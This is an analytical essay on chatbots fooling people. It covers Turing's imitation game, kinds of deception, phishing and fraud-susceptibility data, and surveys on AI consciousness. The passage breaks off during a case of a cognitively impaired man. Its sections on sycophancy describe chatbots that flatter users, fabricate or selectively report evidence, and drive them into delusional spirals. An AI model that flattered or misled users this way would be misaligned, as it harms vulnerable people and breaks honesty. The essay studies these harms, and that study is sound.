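# Chatbots That Fool Some People: How Serious the Harm Is, and What Should Count as Passing a Turing Test

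## The Turing test and the ways a chatbot can deceive people

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, when only a few electronic computers existed and none could hold a conversation. Conversational programs, now called chatbots, appeared in the 1960s, and since then some users have mistaken them for humans or believed other false things about them.

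This has led people to disagree about how serious the harm is if a chatbot deceives only a minority of the people who meet it. They also disagree about whether a machine would show anything important by passing as human for five minutes with an ordinary judge, or for several hours with a panel of specialists. People on all sides use "fooled" to mean quite different mistakes.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a guessing game played by three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and then has to say which is which. The man tries to bring about a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought she would probably do best to answer truthfully, although typing that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type it too. Turing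 then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he found too meaningless to discuss.

In the modern test, Turing's interrogator is called the judge, and the person who competes with the machine is called the human foil. Copeland (2000) explains in *The Turing Test* that the foil must help the judge, while the machine may do anything it can to force a mistake, including answering "No" when the judge asks whether it is a computer. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about thirty seconds and then gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721, and both the delay and the small error make the answer seem more human.

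This is the three-party test, in which one judge must choose between two players, a machine and a foil. Turing also described a two-party version with a single hidden player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) traces this version to a 1948 report, in which a rather poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine" (a chess program that a person works through by hand) and may find it hard to tell which. The conversational form came in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), which replaced the single judge with a jury. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and the hidden player is sometimes really a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

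The choice between the two forms affects what the results mean. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing saw a weakness in the jury version. Jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might say "machine" every time, "without proper consideration". They would identify every machine correctly but get every human wrong. The fooling rate in a two-party test, meaning the share of verdicts in which the machine passes for human, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges accept real people. A three-party test removes most of this problem, because even suspicious judges must call one of the two players human, and a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

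### The 70 per cent forecast

Turing's paper also contains a prediction that has caused a good deal of confusion. He believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits could be programmed to play the game so well that an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. (The Manchester computer of his day could store about 165,000 digits.) Judges would then be wrong at least three times in ten, compared with five times in ten if they guessed. A machine that fooled judges exactly three times in ten would therefore fulfil the prediction but still lose most of its games.

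Turing's paper never makes this prediction a pass mark. He introduced it as one of his own beliefs about the future, several pages after he had set out the game. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges at a 2014 event, the announcement that it had passed was based on the prediction's numbers. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, call that a misreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the number of minutes as adjustable settings of the test that are fixed only in the prediction.

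Turing also made a second forecast, which people quote much less. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said in the 1952 broadcast that it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He may have grown more pessimistic in two years, but from the two dates alone, I think it's more likely that he had two levels of difficulty in mind, and that five minutes with an average judge was the easier one.

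(Correction: the last sentence above should read "The likelier explanation is that he had two different levels of difficulty in mind, and that five minutes with an average judge was the easy one.")

Proudfoot lists three criteria in the literature for passing the test. Some writers use the numbers in Turing's forecast. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing judges that it is the human. A third group, including Temtsin and colleagues, goes back to the guessing game and requires the machine to fool judges as often as a man imitating a woman does. If judges pick the wrong player in 40 out of 100 games with the man, they must also do so in at least 40 out of 100 with the machine. This last rule fits Turing's wording best, since "as often" requires a comparison. But he specified neither the length of a game nor the number of games, so even someone who follows his wording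 has to decide how strict to be. *Who are you?* by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) reports that certain language models have beaten the real human in most five-minute games, but how much five minutes can establish remains an open question.

### Judges who are not experts

In his 1950 forecast, Turing described the judge as an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he added that the jury "should not be expert about machines".

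*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives two reasons for using ordinary people rather than experts as judges. First, Turing had written in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training", and that we are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Experts can explain a machine's behaviour, so they would tend not to regard it as intelligent. Second, Turing expected public opinion about machines to change, and ordinary judges would reflect that change, while specialists might be too close to the subject to notice it.

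The first reason is weaker than it looks because it concerns whether a machine is intelligent, while the judge has to decide which player is human. That question has a correct answer, and knowledge of machines helps in finding it. An expert who spots the machine by a telltale habit has answered correctly. So the 1952 remark is good evidence of the test Turing had in mind, but it gives little support to the idea that ordinary judges make the most convincing test. Turing also wanted his ordinary judges to be active. They could ask anything, and their questions did not have to be real questions, "any more than questions in a law court are really questions".

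### Three false beliefs

The judge in Turing's game can make only one mistake, which is to take the machine for the human, but outside the game a chatbot can lead people into other mistakes.

Identity deception is leading someone to believe that a machine is a human being. Mind attribution is crediting something known to be a machine with feelings, understanding or consciousness, which is an error only if the machine lacks them. A chatbot's answers can also give people false beliefs about other things, such as the dose of a medicine or the date of an election. These mistakes often occur separately. For example, someone who knows they are using a program may still accept a wrong dose from it, while a traveller who takes a bot for a railway clerk may get only correct train times.

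In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher proposed a similar classification for robots, which sorts deceptive signals by their subject. In external state deception, the signal misleads people about the world outside the robot. In superficial state deception, it suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, which covers mistaken mind attribution. In hidden state deception, it conceals something the robot does have. For example, a robot might turn its head away, as if to give people privacy, while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. Danaher has no separate class for identity deception, which falls under both superficial and hidden state deception. A bot that passes for a person suggests a body and a life history that it lacks, and it hides that it is software.

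Danaher argues that superficial state deception is not really deception. He reasons that we have no direct access to anyone's inner states, and that we credit other people with feelings because of how they behave. If consistent behaviour is enough to justify this for people, it should be enough for robots. He concludes that, for ethical purposes, a robot that consistently behaves as though it has a feeling does have it.

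One can dispute the second step. With other people we have more evidence than behaviour, since they share our biology, and with some machines we can read the program and see that nothing in it could be a feeling. Danaher has an answer for simple programs, whose behaviour soon stops being consistent. The disagreement remains only for systems whose behaviour stays consistent. Even if the argument is right about those systems, it doesn't excuse identity deception, because consistent behaviour doesn't make a bot human.

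### Whose intention?

In ordinary speech, deceiving is something one does on purpose, and many philosophers define it as intentionally causing a belief that one takes to be false. If they are right, a chatbot deceives people only if someone intends it to, and there are several candidates for who that could be.

The program is the least certain of the possible deceivers. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that today's language models can pass the test, but that this does not make them capable of "conscious impersonation and deception". He also notes that Turing's game begins with a player who tries to deceive and ends with a judge who cannot tell the players apart. The score is the same whether or not the machine was trying to do anything.

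The maker is a better candidate. In a 1951 lecture, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grows into a form planned in advance. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. That seems too strong, because the 1951 passage is about faking the process of learning, and a year later Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", which somebody has to supply or at least leave room for.

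The intention to deceive can also belong to a user. Suppose a man instructs an ordinary chatbot to pose as a young widow on a dating site, against the rules of the company that built it. The company did not intend to deceive anyone, and it would be odd to attribute the intention to the software when the man has it himself.

The hard cases are those in which nobody quite intends to deceive. Biologists call the eyespots on a moth's wing deceptive because they persist by misleading predators, without supposing that the moth intends to mislead. A chatbot could acquire habits in a similar way. If a developer trains it on users' approval, it may come to produce "I missed you" because people respond well to the phrase, though no one at the company chose it.

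In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for the mild, everyday illusions that designers build into a technology to make it easier to use. A typical example is a voice assistant with a woman's name and a friendly tone. Its owners know it isn't a woman, but they play along, mostly without noticing, which is partly why the illusion works. Natale distinguishes this from deliberate attempts to mislead, but he does not consider it harmless, because people rarely examine an illusion they have stopped noticing.

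When assessing harm, it seems best to define deception by its effect. A woman who sends her savings to a nonexistent widower has lost them whatever anyone intended. Intention matters afterwards, in deciding whom to blame and what they should have done differently.

### Three cases

Most discussions of this subject start with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it according to a rule, and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". In its best-known script it played a psychotherapist. This was a clever choice because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question and not seem ignorant.

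Weizenbaum described two different mistakes people made about ELIZA, which later retellings tend to conflate. His 1966 paper reported identity deception: some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The more famous story comes from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

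The tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's words is known as the ELIZA effect. Turing had already described something like it in 1948, when he wrote that playing chess against a machine gives the feeling of pitting one's wits against "something alive".

The secretary's story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. She may have believed that ELIZA understood her, but even if she didn't, she may have wanted to keep her employer, Weizenbaum, from reading what she typed, as anyone writing a diary might.

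A person who uses a companion app may know that it is software and still believe that it loves them. This may be an error of mind attribution, depending on what the system is like inside. We can settle that for ELIZA by reading its rules, but people still argue about large language models. Even so, one can doubt that the app loves this particular user without settling whether it has any inner states at all. The user is not deceived about the app's identity, and would learn nothing new from an on-screen notice saying "I am an AI." On Danaher's view, the user may not be deceived about love either, provided that the app's conduct is consistent enough. The user could still be a victim of hidden state deception if the affectionate messages serve to keep a subscription going and the app conceals this. The company may have intended only to make an engaging product, which is close to Natale's banal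 deception, except that this user has stopped playing along and started to believe.

The third case is a customer-service bot called Emma. One customer assumes that Emma is a person, while another sees at once that it is a bot. The name is identity deception for the first customer and at most banal deception for the second. The company bears some responsibility for the first customer's mistake, even if it picked the name only to sound friendly, because it could easily have foreseen it. A disclosure law can deal with this by requiring one sentence at the start of the chat. But if Emma also gives both customers the wrong deadline for returning a parcel, the disclosure does not correct that error, and the customer who knew that Emma was a bot loses just as much money as the other.

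### What the judge's verdict records

Of the three kinds of false belief, a Turing test measures only identity deception. The judge decides which player is human, or, with a single player, whether that player is human. A judge who correctly identifies the machine counts as not fooled, even if the machine has convinced the judge that it is lonely or that a false date is correct. Weizenbaum's secretary and the user of the companion app would both have correctly identified the chatbot as a machine.

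The Turing test also measures deception only in questioners who know that one of the two players is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this knowledge as part of the test, so fooling "ordinary observers" in other circumstances is not enough. By that standard, none of ELIZA's successes counted as a pass, although Weizenbaum called the stubbornness of his subjects "a striking form of Turing's test".

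Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, disagrees. He thinks that judges need not know they are judging, and that anyone who accepts an AI-written answer at the top of a page of search results has in effect accepted it as on a par with a knowledgeable human's. This stretches the word "judge" too far, because the reader has formed a belief about the answer but perhaps none about who wrote it. Rapaport himself says that passing or failing a Turing test is irrelevant to the problems of taking such output at face value, which is hard to reconcile with treating the reader as a judge.

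The warning matters for anyone using test results to estimate harm. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the game could serve as a "red flag" for chatbots capable of taking advantage of people. A high fooling rate can be such a red flag, because a program that gets past judges who are looking for a machine will probably get past people who are not. A low rate is much less reassuring, because a program that fails to fool those judges may still fool people like Emma's customers, who only want to know where their parcel is.

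## Whether the people who are fooled are a gullible minority

A fooling rate measures how often people mistake a chatbot for a human, but not how those mistakes are spread across people. If a chatbot passes for human in 30 per cent of its conversations, a gullible 30 per cent of the public could be making all the mistakes while the rest have nothing to worry about, or everyone could be fooled some of the time.

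Gullibility is a lasting disposition to believe things on poor evidence. Psychologists often measure it with questionnaires. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, a study at a university in Chongqing, used a 12-item scale of people's tendency to accept false premises when the information is unreliable. But people without this disposition can make the same mistakes because they are lonely, in a hurry, hoping very much that something is true, or have not been warned. *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation* distinguishes some of these factors by measuring gullibility, the need to belong and perceived social support on separate scales.

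Whether someone was fooled because of gullibility or circumstances affects how likely they are to be fooled again. A gullible woman who falls for a fake dating profile this year may well fall for a fake investment next year, while a woman who fell for the profile because her husband had just died may never be fooled again. The distinction isn't always clear, because some people are lonely for decades, and an observer can't tell a circumstance that never changes from a trait.

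### One fooling rate, several populations

Suppose a chatbot fools 30 per cent of judges in a test where each judge gives a single verdict. It might fool the same 30 people out of 100 every time and never fool the other 70, or it might have a 30 per cent chance of fooling each person in any encounter. Either could produce this test result, but repeated encounters would distinguish them. After ten independent encounters per person, the chatbot would still have fooled only 30 per cent of people in the first case. In the second, each person's chance of never being fooled would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the chatbot would have fooled about 97 per cent of people at least once.

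The number of successful deceptions is the same in both cases, at 300 for every hundred people. In the first population 30 people suffer ten each, while in the second nearly everyone suffers a few. Real populations probably lie somewhere in between, like the middle row here:

| Population | Fooled in one encounter | Fooled both times in two | Fooled at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% always fooled, the rest never | 30% | 30% | 30% |
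| Half fooled 10% of the time, half fooled 50% | 30% | 13% | 83% |
| Everybody fooled 30% of the time | 30% | 9% | 97% |

Two encounters per person are enough, in principle, to measure how much people differ in their chance of making the mistake. If each person's chance is fixed, the share of people who make it twice equals the square of the average chance plus the variance of those chances. In the bottom row the variance is zero, so the share is 0.3², or 9 per cent. With the same average, a higher share means that some people are more prone to the mistake than others.

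Real data are harder to interpret. People may learn from the first encounter, and if both encounters use the same trick, someone who falls only for that trick will look gullible in general. A repeated test also can't distinguish people who are gullible from people who are always lonely. To do that, researchers would have to change people's circumstances, ideally at random, and see who is still fooled.

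### Repeated tests with fake emails

The largest data sets of this kind come from phishing, in which someone poses as a trusted sender by email to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their staff and record who clicks. The same people face a deception again and again, though no chatbot is involved.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which a company sent eight different fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.67 per cent of the emails. If the same people had clicked every time, only about 6 per cent of employees would ever have clicked. If every employee had been equally likely to click, about 37 per cent would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was 32 per cent, far closer to the estimate for equally likely clickers.

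Still, more employees clicked repeatedly than chance would produce. About 9.8 per cent clicked at least twice, compared with an expected 7.2 per cent if everyone were equally likely to click. But some of that excess came from the experiment itself, because the company had randomly assigned employees to see a short warning above the suspicious emails, a detailed warning, or none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, and the other two groups 1,427 and 1,289 times. If everyone in the same group had the same chance of clicking, about 8.3 per cent would have clicked at least twice. The difference in warnings therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the excess that might otherwise look like gullibility.

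Teaching people after their mistakes worked much worse than warning them beforehand. Half the employees saw a training page whenever they were fooled, and they went on to click more often than the other half (3,593 times versus 3,087).

A later experiment gives more support to the idea of a vulnerable group. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months at a large American healthcare organisation with more than 19,500 employees. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, only 10 per cent had clicked in the first month, but more than half had by the eighth. SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that 56 per cent failed at least once, more than a quarter at least twice, and nearly 10 per cent three times or more.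 If all employees had been equally likely to fail, and 56 per cent had still failed at least once, only about 18 per cent would have failed at least twice and 4 per cent three times or more. Some employees may have received more convincing emails, since the researchers varied these at random, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. One employee fell for every email, like the always-fooled people in the example.

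People differ in how easily fake emails fool them, but only in degree. Most of those who clicked in the first experiment did so on only one of eight emails, which is little evidence that they are gullible in general.

### Looking for the gullible judges

Turing tests could supply the same kind of evidence, because judges usually give more than one verdict. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports two five-minute studies and a fifteen-minute one in which some models passed for human at least as often as the real people did. The judges then answered a survey about themselves. In the five-minute studies, with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use predicted who would identify the human correctly. Gender predicted accuracy among the online participants but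 not among the students. In the fifteen-minute study, with 205 participants, no demographic variable predicted accuracy. Jones and Bergen conclude that the ability to tell people from machines is "relatively homogeneous among the population".

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data allow. Each judge in the five-minute studies gave only four verdicts, each on a different type of machine. A judge who guesses every time will get at least three of the four right 31 per cent of the time, so one judge's score is weak evidence of either skill or gullibility. This noise could easily hide a real difference between people. People may also differ in some lasting way unrelated to age or experience. Jones and Bergen have published their data, so someone could check whether more judges were repeatedly wrong than chance would explain.

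The survey counts against the popular belief that people who know about chatbots are safe from them. Some of the judges' worst-looking mistakes also had reasons behind them. Judges took ELIZA for the human in nearly a quarter of their verdicts on it. Jones and Bergen allow that some of these judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but many picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, reasoning sensibly from an outdated belief that an AI wouldn't behave that way.

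The machine's instructions affected the judges' accuracy much more than anything about the judges themselves. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute studies. The judges had been right 69 per cent of the time when the machine had no persona prompt, meaning instructions to play a particular human character, and 40 per cent of the time when it had one. The judges who looked very gullible in the persona-prompted games were largely the same people who did better in the others, because Jones and Bergen had matched each judge with machines of both kinds.

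### Age and cognitive decline

Research on fraud partly supports the common idea that easy victims are old, but susceptibility is more clearly linked to declining mental ability than to age itself. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* reports that people whose mental abilities had declined faster were more susceptible to scams, even among those without dementia. A decline one standard deviation faster was associated with about the same increase in susceptibility as being five years older. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, cites a correlation of −0.30 between overall cognition and susceptibility to fraud, which accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between people.

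Another problem is what "susceptibility" means in this literature. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* measures it by asking people how far they agree with five statements, on topics such as telemarketing and offers that seem too good to be true. Answers like these correlate with risk factors for becoming a victim, but they don't show whether anyone lost money. A forgetful man whose daughter handles his post may score as highly susceptible without ever losing money to a scam.

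Other findings fit the stereotype less well. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* compared 50 older Japanese people with cognitive decline and 51 without, and found that within the declining group, those with better cognition were more vulnerable. One possible reason is that people need a certain level of ability to be scammed, since a caller can't persuade someone who no longer answers the phone. In the eight-email experiment, the employees most at risk were aged 18 and 19, and those in their fifties did worse than both those in their twenties and those over 60. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* calls earlier findings on which demographic groups fall victim to fraud "mixed and inconclusive".

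Cognitive decline is probably the best candidate for a lasting vulnerability that researchers could identify in advance, but it is far from enough to distinguish the people who get fooled from those who don't.

### An expert and his Russian girlfriend

The psychologist Robert Epstein should have been hard to fool. In the early 1990s he directed the Loebner Prize competition, an annual contest in which judges try to tell computer programs from people, and by 2007 he was editing a 600-page book on the subject. *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007) describes how he had spent nearly four months writing affectionate emails to what he concluded was a chatbot.

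He met "Ivana", as he calls her, through an online dating service. Her photograph showed a slim brunette, and she supposedly lived near him in California. Her clumsy English suggested that she was a recent immigrant, which didn't put him off because all four of his grandparents came from Russia. She soon admitted that she lived in Russia, but her emails were so warm that he kept writing. She told him that her friends and parents were happy she had met him.

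After two months Epstein began to feel uneasy. There had been no phone calls, and Ivana was vague about meeting. She kept writing about her mother and her friends, never about films or politics, and she ignored his mention of Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown. In January she described a walk in the park. Epstein looked up the weather in Nizhny Novgorod and found that it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (−11 °C) and snowing heavily. He asked her about this and got no answer. Finally he sent her a line of random typing, signed "With love", and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

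Epstein gives two explanations for his mistake. He had wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him, and the program had lowered his expectations by posing as someone who wrote English badly. Both are about the situation. His knowledge of chatbots was no help because he wasn't using it. At the Loebner contest he had known that some of the players were machines, while on a dating site he was looking for a girlfriend. Once he did start testing Ivana, a single message was enough. (Jones and Bergen's judges were also unusually accurate when they typed nonsense or said something strange.)

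The case is not clear-cut, because Epstein never found out who or what had written the emails. A human swindler sending prewritten letters in order would also have ignored the question about the snow and answered the gibberish with the next letter. In either case, Ivana was not the woman in the photograph, and an expert on exactly this kind of deception took about two months to become even slightly concerned.

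### How many people think chatbots are conscious

Epstein was wrong about whether he was talking to a person. Surveys give a rough count of how many people hold a different belief, that AIs have minds, although the results vary enormously. The newest, Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), reports that about 17 per cent of Americans think some current AIs are sentient, based on a survey of 1,344 adults in November 2026. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the figure was 18 per cent.

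Surprisingly, the share of believers stayed near 17 per cent while chatbots went from clumsy to fluent. Sentience Institute questioned a fresh sample of people each time, so the steady figure doesn't establish that there is a fixed minority of believers. The believers of 2026 could be the same sort of people as those of 2021, or many of the earlier ones could have changed their minds while others took their place. The 30 per cent figure has the same problem, and only a survey that questioned the same people again could solve it.

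Other surveys have found much higher figures. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* reports a University of Waterloo study in which two-thirds of respondents thought chatbots were conscious in some form. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* gives a figure of 36.3 per cent across more than 70 countries, but this counts everyone who has ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A person can feel this for a moment without believing it afterwards.

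*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked people how likely it was that any AI system had subjective experience. The median answer was 5 per cent among 825 American adults and 1 per cent among 582 AI researchers. The averages were higher and proportionally much closer, at 16 and 12 per cent, because some people in both groups gave high numbers. If taking AI experience seriously were mainly a sign of gullibility, we would expect a wider gap between the public and AI researchers.

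Even a plain "yes" may not express a belief. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious", from pretence to delusion. A respondent might say it because it seems expected, or to show loyalty to an online community of fans. A user of a companion app might treat it as true only in imagination, as a reader does with a character in a novel. Someone else might decide to act as if chatbots were conscious, just in case. None of these people need have a false belief. Peters thinks many of the others deserve blame for going beyond the evidence, but a survey that offers only "yes" and "no" puts them all in the same group.

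### Mercier's case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further and argues that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. His evolutionary argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) is that communication can last only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. If listeners believed whatever speakers wanted them to, they would do better to stop listening, and natural selection would favour those who did. Since humans communicate constantly, Mercier infers that we must be fairly good at telling which messages to accept.

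He calls these abilities "open vigilance". We check what we hear against what we already believe, weigh the reasons people offer, and keep track of who is competent and whose interests match ours. When we lack the information for this, he thinks, we tend to fall back on disbelief. In support, he cites evidence that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns change far fewer minds than people tend to think, and mostly succeed when they tell people what they already wanted to hear.

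Millions of people profess absurd beliefs, but Mercier argues that they mostly don't act on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was holding abused children in its basement. Many Americans told pollsters that they believed something of the sort, yet almost none of them acted as if they really thought children were being tortured there. One man did turn up with a rifle, but he was an exception. Survey answers about conscious chatbots could well be similar. Someone who ticks "yes" and then closes the app without a second thought probably doesn't believe the chatbot is conscious in the way that they believe their dog can feel pain.

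Mercier's argument is good evidence that the public doesn't believe everything it is told. It is weaker as reassurance about chatbots, because its evolutionary premise is about the long-run average of dealings between people. For almost all of history, only a person could write a fluent, affectionate letter, so people had no reason to check whether the writer was human. Epstein's story fits the theory fairly well. He checked the letters against what he knew, and the checks worked, but he started late because he had no reason to suspect that kind of fraud. Mercier also concedes that people readily accept claims that fit their existing views, and a chatbot that agrees with its user makes such claims.

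### Rational users and flattering chatbots

If gullibility were the whole explanation, a perfectly rational person would be safe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean becoming more and more confident of something false over a long series of conversations with a chatbot. They suspected the cause was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

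The model has one user, one chatbot and one question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In truth they are. The user starts at 50 per cent and revises her opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In each round:

1. She states an opinion, which she picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 per cent of the time.
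2. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A flattering one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up.
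4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

Each report that points the wrong way multiplies her odds in favour of the falsehood by 1.5, so the first one takes her from 50 to 60 per cent. To become 99 per cent sure, she must receive twelve more reports that point the wrong way than the right way. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens. With a flattering one, a small early drift towards the falsehood makes her more likely to voice it, the chatbot then gives her more support for it, and she becomes surer still.

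Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of flattery. When the chatbot flattered in just 10 per cent of its replies, significantly more users reached 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. When it flattered in every reply, half did. The simulated users all began with the same belief and reasoned in the same way, but luck in the first few rounds led some to become certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. An observer who saw only the final beliefs would see a deluded minority and might well look for a flaw in them to explain the difference.

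Stopping the chatbot from making things up helps, but it can still choose which true evidence to report. In 64 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.6²), at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way, so a flattering chatbot can usually find something true to support a false opinion. An impartial chatbot would report misleading evidence only 40 per cent of the time.

This user could fairly be called gullible, because she never considers that the chatbot might be flattering her, however often it agrees. Chandra and colleagues therefore added an informed user, who knows how flattering chatbots work and estimates from the replies how much this one flatters. She is fooled much less often, and heavy flattery hardly affects her because she notices it and disregards what the chatbot says. But when the chatbot flatters in between 10 and 50 per cent of its replies, she still becomes convinced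 of the falsehood more often than with an impartial one. A flatterer that reports only truths fools her more often than one that makes things up, probably because its bias is harder to spot.

Her risk is small, however, because a rational person who starts with even odds and has a correct picture of the chatbot can't often become very sure of something false. Averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible, her chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its result, since ideal reasoners are in serious danger only when they are wrong about the chatbot. The result also fits Mercier's view fairly well, because the informed user is vigilant in roughly his sense and her vigilance mostly works.

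Knowing about flattery may help real users less than it helps ideal reasoners. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks of using a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues note that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them but continued to spiral. The flattery in such cases can be blatant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots in the real conversations it examined ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. One user was told that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Because these logs come from spirals, they can't show how many other people received the same compliments and dismissed them.

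It is also hard to tell afterwards whether someone like Torres was unusually gullible to begin with. A simulated user who has become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood will repeat it in nearly every later round, so anyone who measured her beliefs repeatedly from then on would count her among the people who are always fooled. To find out whether she is, researchers would have to start her again with a different chatbot and a question she had no opinion on yet.

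## Whether a harm that falls on few people can be serious

Even if chatbots don't single out an especially gullible group, they may still fool only a few people, and one might conclude that the problem isn't serious. People seldom spell this argument out, but it has four steps:

1. Chatbots deceive only a few people.
2. A harm that falls on few people is a small harm.
3. The people they deceive could have known better.
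4. So the harm is not serious.

If small harms are never serious, the conclusion follows regardless of what the victims could have known. The point about what they could have known is a fallback, because someone who admits that the harm is large can still say that the victims brought it on themselves. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that only the people who were fooled get hurt.

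### How many people are "a few"?

A harm that affects a small share of a product's users can still affect many people if the product has hundreds of millions of users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Multiplying the two gives 560,000 people, the figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

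The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show these signs every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI based these figures on signs of illness in conversations, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT deceived or made ill. Someone in a manic episode may believe nothing false about ChatGPT and may have learnt nothing false from it. Psychosis existed long before chatbots, so some of these users were surely ill before they used ChatGPT, and some may have used it because they were ill. To find out how many crises ChatGPT causes, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

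The estimate may not even be a good count of people with these symptoms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would be right about 99.95 per cent of healthy users, but about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged would be false alarms and only 160,000 would be real cases. The system will also miss people who hide their symptoms. OpenAI warned that its estimates, which describe only the autumn of 2025, might change materially.

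Still, a tiny share of users can be a lot of people. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a hundred of those 560,000, it would harm 5,600 people in a week.

A defender of chatbots can reply that the benefits grow with the audience too, so a product that helps 999 people for every one it hurts is no worse with a billion users than with a thousand. That is a good argument against abolishing the product, but it doesn't make the harm less serious. Doctors consider a rare fatal reaction to a vaccine serious even when the vaccine saves far more people than it kills, and they try to find out who is at risk.

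### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The seriousness of a harm also depends on how badly it hurts each victim. The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* reports that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had been in a diminished state since a stroke almost ten years earlier and had recently got lost while walking near his home. In March 2025 he alarmed his wife, Linda, by packing for a trip to see a friend in New York.

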